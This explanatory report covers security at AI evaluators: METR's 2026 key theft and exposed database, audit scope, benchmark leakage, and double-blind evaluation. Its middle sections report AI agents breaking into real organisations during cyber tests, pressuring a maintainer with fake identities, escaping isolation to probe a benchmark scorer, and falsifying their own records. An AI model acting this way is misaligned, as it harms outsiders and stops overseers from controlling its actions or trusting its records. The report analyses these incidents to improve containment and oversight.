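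Apollo also reduces the risk from theft by limiting what it creates. It promises never to train a model for catastrophically dangerous behaviour, and runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. METR's published security measures contain no similar promise, though they deal more with protecting information than with choosing experiments.

### The key stolen in March

In August 2026 METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from earlier in the year. It sorted its data into four categories, a simplified scheme:

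1. Material that METR has published.
2. Unpublished results that involve only public models, and keys to those models.
3. Outputs from private models or with hidden reasoning, and keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive company information, such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents.

METR puts strict barriers around the third and fourth categories and tries to make the first two easy to work with. Both incidents began in the first two categories.

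The first, in March, began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material.

1. The researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a METR key for public models. The researcher deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login.
2. The application on the server was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written much of the code. A flaw in it silently switched off the login and left the server open to anyone for several days.
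3. An attacker found the server. METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents, in the hope of finding keys.
4. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key and got it, then added another means of getting back into the server.
5. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, at a cost of about $600,000 in credits.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits and not a direct loss to METR, because the developer had supplied them for free.

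The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day, which most organisations would notice quickly. But METR was used to running huge evaluations and seeing odd errors during them, many of which didn't reflect heavy use. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR also received no bill because it wasn't paying for the usage, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

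Free tokens therefore create a security risk as well as making evaluators more dependent on developers. An evaluator that pays nothing has no bill to reveal unexpected usage, so it needs another safeguard, such as a daily budget for each key and an alert when usage exceeds it. Developers share some of the responsibility, since they decide whether their keys can have spending limits.

METR's controls on logins and devices did not apply, because the researcher had put a METR key on a machine that METR did not manage. METR's monitoring failed, since the stolen key was METR's own and the extra usage continued for three weeks.

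The information barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no keys or data from the two sensitive categories. The attacker could steal only access to models that anyone could pay to use. The result might have been much worse if someone working on an unreleased model had made the same mistake, although METR's private network and proxy should make it harder to use sensitive access from a personal server.

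Once METR realised the usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the leak to the server and shut it down. It revoked the researcher's access, replaced every key and password on the server, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Calif, its security consultant, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR then clarified its rules on putting METR keys or data on outside machines, and began requiring a security review before a researcher makes an application public. It also widened its monitoring, cut meaningless alerts and added spending alerts where it could.

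The clearer rules are necessary, but they rely on researchers to follow them. A key that worked only from METR's own network would have been nearly useless to the thief, though the developer would have to offer such keys. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials, which also limits the damage, because a thief can't run up a bill for three weeks with a key that expires after a day.

### The exposed database in May

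The second incident was potentially more serious, though no known theft resulted. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models.

The attackers tested stolen passwords, scanned METR's new services for weaknesses, tried to obtain login tokens and sent staff fake messages. They also relied heavily on AI agents to search for flaws automatically. This automation puts small evaluators at greater risk, because an attacker no longer needs to spend much time on each target.

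At around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer, a website where anyone can read records of its tests. The tool was meant to return only public data, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. METR had intended the database to hold only results from public models. By mistake, it also held some outputs from the third category, such as those of private models.

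An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the tool offline and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without setting off any error messages.

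That is probably right, but it depends on METR's records of what the attackers did. METR later expanded its logging of database queries, so the earlier logs may have had gaps.

Two barriers failed here. METR had not fully separated its public website from its internal data, and sensitive outputs had ended up in a less protected database. METR's silos control who can open a transcript, but they offer little protection once a transcript is in the wrong place. An automatic check that blocked private models' outputs from general databases would address this problem directly.

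After the tip, METR quickly switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out what was happening. This also took the faulty tool offline. But METR restored the tool a few days later without noticing the bug, and learnt of the problem only when the researcher reported it. The attackers did not try the tool again.

METR's response and the tool's built-in restriction to public data gave some protection, but METR was also lucky that the attackers did not look closely at the right place and that the person who did was honest. Paying the reward was sensible because it gives the next person who finds a flaw a reason to tell METR.

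METR now runs its public services in a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. This is a better remedy than fixing the individual bug, because it should also limit the damage from bugs nobody has found yet. Calif carried out further test attacks. METR also hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer, shut down systems it no longer needed, and began monitoring its keys for unusual use.

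METR told the developer about the March theft during its response, but the public did not learn of it until about five months later. Some delay is reasonable while an organisation repairs its defences. Several AI companies read the account before publication and prompted minor wording changes. The published version still includes embarrassing details that other evaluators can learn from, such as the restored tool and the three weeks in which the theft went unnoticed.

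### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

Developers can't inspect every evaluator's security themselves, so they often rely on an outside examination. SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants in which an independent accountant examines an organisation's controls. The examination can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data correctly). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains the accountant's opinion and a statement by the organisation's management.

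The two types of SOC report differ mainly in the period the accountant examines. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type I report covers the design and implementation of controls at a single point in time, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over 6 to 18 months. For Type II, accountants check random samples from the whole period. They might pick several people who left the organisation and check that each lost access on time.

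ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. According to ISO/IEC (2022), it requires an organisation to assess and treat its security risks, and to keep improving how it does so. The requirements apply to organisations of any size, and all the core ones are mandatory. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* notes that senior managers must also review the security management system at planned intervals. An outside body can certify that the organisation complies.

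| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do suitable controls exist on a given date? | Did they also work over several months? | Does the organisation manage its security risks systematically? |
| Result | An accountant's report | An accountant's report, with the tests and their results | A certificate |
| What it leaves open | Whether people follow the controls from day to day | Flaws that the samples miss, and anything outside the agreed scope | Whether a particular control would stop a particular attack |

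METR refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification", but arc42's *SOC 2* explains that, strictly speaking, SOC 2 produces a report, while ISO 27001 produces a certificate. The difference matters because people tend to ask only whether an organisation has a certificate, whereas the useful parts of a SOC 2 report are often in its description of what the accountant examined.

Apollo said in November 2025 that it was working towards SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. If Apollo obtains both, together they would give stronger assurance than METR's Type I report.

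### What METR's report covered

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* describes METR's main evaluation platform as it was on 1 August 2025. In an opinion signed that December, the accounting firm Insight Assurance found that METR had designed suitable controls, provided that they worked in practice. The firm did not test whether they did.

The scope included the servers that run evaluations, the stored results, the proxy through which researchers reach models and a "web viewer". It excluded developer sandboxes (where staff try out code), accounts outside the main production system and the security of Amazon's cloud, on which METR runs the platform. It also covered only the security category, not confidentiality. Developers might have expected both, since METR holds so many of their secrets, although the security criteria also deal with unauthorised access.

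Within this scope, METR committed to fairly demanding rules. It reviews staff access every quarter, scans continuously for software flaws and fixes critical ones within three days. It also removes a departing employee's access within three days, which gives someone who leaves angry rather a long time to misuse it.

The March theft happened almost entirely outside the report's scope. The report excluded even METR's own sandboxes, so it could give no assurance about a researcher's personal server. It described monitoring for unusual activity across METR's "key platforms", but the attacker presumably used the stolen key directly with the developer, bypassing METR's proxy. A Type II report with the same scope would probably have missed the problem too.

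It is harder to tell whether the report covered the system involved in the May incident. METR doesn't state whether the "web viewer" in the report is the public transcript viewer that exposed the query tool. The report describes a system whose web pages open only to authorised users on METR's private network, which does not fit a public website. The public viewer may have been a separate service outside the report's scope, in which case the accountant had no reason to examine it. Or METR may have opened the viewer to the public after August 2025, a change that a Type I report couldn't have taken into account.

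The incidents don't show that the accountant's opinion was wrong. METR's design included separate networks and restricted access to sensitive data, and the restrictions on who holds sensitive keys limited the damage in March. But attackers can target systems outside an audit's scope, and researchers who need to try things quickly will often work near the limits of what it covers.

A developer could reasonably ask an evaluator for a SOC 2 Type II report that covers every system holding the developer's keys or outputs, any public websites that connect to those systems, and the rules for personal machines. The developer should also ask for the results of recent test attacks, because checking a sample of access reviews would be unlikely to reveal a bug like the one in METR's query tool. METR's account of its incidents usefully supplements its SOC 2 report because it shows how the controls performed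 when someone attacked them.

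## Keeping AI agents under test from harming outsiders

An AI agent under test can harm people outside the test. If an evaluator asks an agent to break into a practice network that is connected to the internet, the agent may break into a real system instead. This happened several times in 2026.

An evaluator owes outsiders containment, meaning technical limits that keep the agent under test from affecting systems outside the test. A developer that distrusts an evaluator's security can refuse to share a model with it, but outsiders can't protect themselves this way because they don't know that the test is taking place. The evaluator also often makes the agent more dangerous by switching off the developer's safeguards. It runs the test because nobody yet knows what the model can do, so it can't reasonably assume that the model will behave well.

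Good evaluations protect the public, but that is a weak justification for exposing a few outsiders to even a small risk. A company whose database an agent breaks into gets almost none of that benefit, and several precautions that might have prevented the 2026 incidents would have taken little effort.

### Three tests that reached real targets

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must get into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had caused the breaches:

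- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company.
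- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Irregular, an evaluation company, supplied the test environment, and Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company had noticed.

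The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two practice networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

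AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of AISI's test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Some of the runs influenced others, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

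The largest case came earlier in July, when OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

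| | Anthropic's models | AISI's test | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the test | Irregular and Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Meant to be closed |
| When the agents acted | From April | 25 to 28 July | 11 to 13 July |
| How the evaluator found out | Search of old runs, 23 to 24 July | Security alert, 28 July | At least a week after the misbehaviour began |
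| When victims learnt of it | From 27 July | Before AISI published | Before OpenAI knew its models were responsible |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | By 26 August | 21 July |

### Closing the network and watching the run

When two organisations share a test, one of them should be clearly responsible for checking that the agent can't reach the internet. That organisation can check by trying to connect from inside the test environment before the agent starts. Anthropic accepts that careful checks like this could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A false assurance in the prompt made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

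Containment also shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents in three different exercises can't establish that.

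Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the research model, which was instructed to attack and given false information about where it was. This view is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising the truth, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. The type of failure affects what needs fixing, but not the harm to the victims.

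Neither Anthropic nor AISI had real-time monitoring that could catch an agent attacking outsiders. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, the fourth day of the activity. Staff then ended every run within about an hour and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. So staff at both organisations had the authority to stop a test, but they weren't monitoring closely enough to do so in time. The activity at AISI began on a Saturday. An evaluator that leaves agents running over a weekend needs a named person on duty who receives the alerts and can end the run without asking anyone.

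Badly designed tasks made misbehaviour more likely. Many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that, unknown to the benchmark's designers, were impossible to solve as intended. AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data, and Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

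Evaluators should make tasks solvable and state their limits, but they also need a closed network. In some of AISI's runs, the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

### Searching old runs and telling people

Harmful runs can be very rare. Anthropic's six were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, so someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. An evaluator therefore needs to search every run automatically and have experts read whatever the search flags. AISI did roughly this with its 122 runs and is now auditing its older evaluations too.

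Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found breaches that the victims it could reach had not detected. Those victims might never have found out if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. This is probably the best argument for public disclosure, since other evaluators can't search for a problem they don't know about.

Evaluators should notify victims as soon as they identify them, and before telling the public. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July but did not send its notices until the following Monday, and it had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published. That delay was short compared with the months since April, but the owners could have changed the credentials the models had taken as soon as they were told. Anthropic also alerted the registry that had hosted Mythos 5's software, but it does not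 report any separate effort to contact the owners of the other systems that ran the software.

AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its report. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI's report doesn't date these notices, so readers can't judge whether they were prompt. OpenAI did worst on promptness because it didn't know there was anything to report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

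METR has published very little about its own runs. On 31 August 2026, it wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that it would soon share a more detailed update. The list of updates on its website included no such report through 5 November. METR did not state how many runs it had scanned, how many of them had internet access or what the scan could detect. Without these details, readers can't tell whether no hacking occurred or the scan missed it. Evaluators should describe their searches as fully when they find nothing as when they find a breach.

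### How realistic a test needs to be

The simplest way to protect outsiders is to cut off internet access in every test, but this may make a model seem less capable than it would be in the hands of human attackers, who can look things up and download tools. If a developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, far more outsiders could be harmed than in any test. AISI left internet access on for this reason, and says that doing so has been common practice among evaluators.

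AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, which is a good reason to give them some internet access but a much weaker reason to give them unrestricted access. An evaluator can allow downloads without letting agents send messages to strangers or publish code. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that it could usually measure what it wanted without an open connection. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now intends to require a reason each time it grants internet access.

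Open internet access can also make the test results unreliable. If an agent spends its time deceiving a software maintainer, its run doesn't measure how well it can attack the practice network. If agents reuse what earlier agents left online, the evaluator can't treat their runs as independent.

With the internet open, AISI saw an agent try to manipulate real people without specific prompting, which it had never seen before. A sealed test might not have revealed this, but that does little to justify the open access, because almost any accident teaches investigators something. AISI can now study the behaviour with volunteers who have agreed to be targets, on a private copy of the websites involved. Such a copy would cost more to build and would probably miss some of what happens on the live internet, so evaluators should report what the agent couldn't reach and how that might have lowered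 its score.

Realistic details can be dangerous even in a test that is supposed to be sealed. Anthropic notes that cyber exercises commonly include such details, so a model can't tell from them whether a target is real. An obviously fake company name would be safer, but it could also reveal to the model that it is being tested. An evaluator could avoid this trade-off by registering the web addresses of its fictional companies, so that an agent that escaped and visited those addresses would not reach an outsider.

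### Who investigates an incident

Because an organisation that investigates its own accident has a stake in the findings, OpenAI let three outsiders examine how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Most concerned what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for one on whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question was fair because of the impossible tasks. The agreement left out the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and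 planned fixes. It also left out everything after 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The researchers originally had two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages between agents and tried to trace each one to its author. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

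The researchers had offered to publish with a clear warning about the gaps in their transcripts, and OpenAI at first preferred this to assembling a fuller set. But after a second visit and another draft that stressed the problem, OpenAI supplied many more transcripts and invited them back in mid-August. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on their main message board. From it, the researchers learned that agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Other investigators should check for such gaps too, because a company can leave out important evidence without meaning to.

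In total the researchers spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff. They published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. Wijk and colleagues are candid about the limits of what they could do:

- They could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30.
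- They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. One of these agents described another agent's malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either.
- They worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions.

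The reliance on Sol is the most troubling of these for future investigations. The researchers did not notice Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have. A model from another company would have had less reason to be lenient, though OpenAI might not want to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers could avoid both problems, if it were capable enough.

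OpenAI did not write the conclusions, and its willingness to supply more data made the report much better. But OpenAI set the period under investigation, selected the early evidence and could remove confidential details. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved in those few days, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### What METR had proposed

METR published a general proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. The Decoder describes the questions and access METR had in mind, which went well beyond what OpenAI allowed.

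| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Establish what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they colluded or deceived | Covered, up to 13 July |
| Find out whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge the planned remedies | Out of scope |
| Run every model involved | Sol only |
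| See complete transcripts, or rebuild the incident | Most of the relevant transcripts, after two further visits |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over about two and a half weeks |

The most important omission is the cause of the agents' behaviour. If a particular stage of training rewarded it, a better-sealed test environment would protect outsiders from the next test but leave the tendency in the model. METR suggests searching the training data for similar incidents and, for a deeper investigation, removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes, which would require at least partly retraining the model. A developer might reasonably object to the cost and to showing outsiders how it trains its models.

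METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, and the Hugging Face investigation works well as a first stage. A company under less pressure might be tempted to stop there, so agreeing at the start on when the deeper stage will begin would help.

Somebody also has to decide which incidents are serious enough for an outside investigation. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, too many to spend months investigating each one. A company will tend to see its own incidents as minor. One workable rule would be to require an outside investigation whenever an agent attacks someone who had no part in the test, even if the attack fails. That would cover all three 2026 cases described here.

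METR may soon investigate the other two. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and could query the relevant models. METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but they had not settled the scope when AISI published its report. Because AISI is one of METR's funders, METR would at least need to disclose this prominently, and an evaluator without the tie would be a better choice. METR would also need an outside reviewer if the promised search of its own runs turned up a breach.

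## Where security protects the evidence and where it hinders checking it

Anyone who investigates an incident or rechecks a score relies on the evaluator's tests and records. If someone has leaked the tests or altered the records, even a careful, independent reviewer may reach a false conclusion. Strict security lowers this risk, but it also keeps out people who might have noticed an honest mistake.

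### How a leak becomes a false result

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a search for memorised test questions in four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and kept writing after answering it. A model that had not memorised the test should make up new questions in the same format. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out real questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with the official solutions, and once copied a spelling mistake from the original.

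When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak, but it may also be too lenient because it catches only exact copies.

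Hidden scoring rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the model listed all four ranges that the hidden scoring test checks. A good musician could guess those ranges but would not list them as instructions. While solving tasks normally, the model stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

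How much a given leak raises a score is harder to measure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, did so by leaking tests on purpose. Singh created 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue as to which was right, then trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks and compared their results on the same tasks. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. These sizes partly reflect Singh's choices, such as repeating each answer 32 times in the training data. The gain was about as large after Singh reworded the tasks, which is more worrying because a search for exact copies would miss reworded ones.

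Altered records can mislead people just as badly. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 200 tests of a dangerous skill, then changes 20 of those passes to failures. Its score falls from 30% to 20%, and it looks safer than it is. Agents have already tampered with records on a small scale. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that some had falsified parts of their own. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the international network's guidance covers keeping appropriate logs. Detailed logs help only if the agent can't edit them, so evaluators should write them to a separate system as the test runs.

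A leaked test date matters in fewer cases. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer supplies the model, so it already knows the date. But an evaluator might test a public model unannounced, for example to see whether its safeguards still work. A developer that knew the date could tighten its filters for a week or serve a different version. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the version that makes the most money may not be the one that does best in an evaluation, which gives developers a reason to swap versions.

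A developer can skew an evaluation without a leak by choosing which version of its model to submit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then tell whether users were getting the model that was tested, as long as the developer couldn't attach the same identifier to two different models.

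### What SecureBio's rules catch

SecureBio combines several protections for its tests, including a canary string, which is a unique marker placed in the test files. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that developers can use such strings to filter test pages out of training data, and testers can use them to check whether a model has seen the test.

| SecureBio's rule | What it detects or prevents | What it misses |
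|---|---|---|
| Keep a holdout set, and regularly compare scores on it with scores on other tasks | Detects a model that does suspiciously well on the shared tasks | Small leaks, and leaks of the holdout itself |
| Add canary strings, and look for tasks that have become public | Detects copies that still carry the marker | Reworded copies, and copies without the marker |
| Withhold solutions and scoring information for private tests | Prevents a developer from training on the official answers | A developer that keeps the questions and works out the answers |
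| Report only overall scores | Prevents a developer from seeing which tasks its model failed | A developer that keeps its model's answers and grades them itself |

SecureBio also forbids firms from training on any part of its evaluations. This deters deliberate cheating but does less to prevent accidental training on them, because a developer may not know what is in its training data.

Canary strings work best against carelessness. Someone who wanted to cheat could delete the marker, and people who paste a question into a forum may leave it out without thinking. A model that can reproduce the marker was almost certainly trained on the file, but one that can't may still have been trained on the questions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that training on altered versions of test questions can help a model almost as much as training on clean examples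 of the same kind.

A holdout set can reveal a leak even if nobody ever finds the leaked copy, but it has to be large enough. Take an invented test of 200 shared tasks and a model that can really solve 40% of them. A fifth of the tasks have leaked, and the model solves 95% of those. Its score on the shared tasks is then

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%

On 50 equally difficult holdout tasks, it would score about 40%. A gap of 11 points looks large, but scores on so few tasks vary a lot by chance. The standard error of the gap, roughly the amount by which chance typically moves it, is

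√(0.51 × 0.49 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.078

or 7.8 points. The expected gap is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously. The actual gap will be larger or smaller than expected, so the last column gives the chance that it passes this bar.

| Holdout tasks | Standard error of the gap | Expected gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the leak |
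|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 points | 1.4 | 29% |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 2.2 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.8 | 81% |

So the small holdout would usually miss a leak that had raised the score by more than a quarter, and even the 200-task holdout would miss it fairly often. An evaluator that finds no significant mismatch should state how large a leak it could have detected.

A gap can also appear without a leak if the holdout tasks are harder. The evaluator can check this by running both sets on an older model trained before the test existed. If the older model shows the same gap, difficulty is the likely cause.

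Large holdouts are expensive when experts have to write every task. Keeping 200 of the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test private, for example, would leave only 122 to share. A large reserve is easier to maintain when the questions are simpler. MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, has 24,000 prompts for AILuminate, its test of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. It plans to replace prompts when measurements suggest that they no longer distinguish well between models.

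MLCommons also offers developers an online practice test. Its *Technical Users* explains that the test uses a random selection of about half the official prompts. Developers can't publish practice results under the MLCommons name, but a developer that saved the prompts would have seen about half of the real test. Drawing practice prompts from a separate set would avoid this.

### When both sides have secrets

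However large the holdout, an evaluator that tests a closed model through its API sends every question to the developer's servers and must trust the developer not to keep copies. Bucknall and colleagues say that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, rather than the fully private one. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but then it would have to trust the evaluator with its most valuable asset. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark.

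Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs from the evaluator. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> are the same things for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

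Under the definition, each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. Assurances also count as information, so the definition covers an evaluator that needs proof it is testing the right model.

Until now, evaluators have mostly relied on developers' promises. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on Google's behalf that contracts and rules against logging have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential. That may be true, but evaluators have little way to confirm it. For example, outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise about FrontierMath.

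### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google and several partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, without either side handing over its secrets in readable form. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software, PySyft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), also a nonprofit, acted as evaluator. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

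The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. Without such a signature, whoever runs the computer could return results from a different program. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

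1. One party starts the enclave on a rented machine. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its prompts and its own code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may contain hidden sections to protect trade secrets, but a program checks that these use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
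5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the output to whoever they agreed should have it.

AVERI decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation of the same model, using its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The pilot showed that the procedure can work with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK institute, had used only the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both of which were public. But the public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

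AVERI also still had to take a good deal on trust:

- **Some of Google's code.** Removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Its source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process. However, each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can rebuild it and check that the result is identical.
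- **Google's verification service.** Google itself signed and verified the report of what was running in the enclave.
- **The chip makers.** Some of the lowest-level software is closed, and the whole system fails if the secret keys built into the chips leak.

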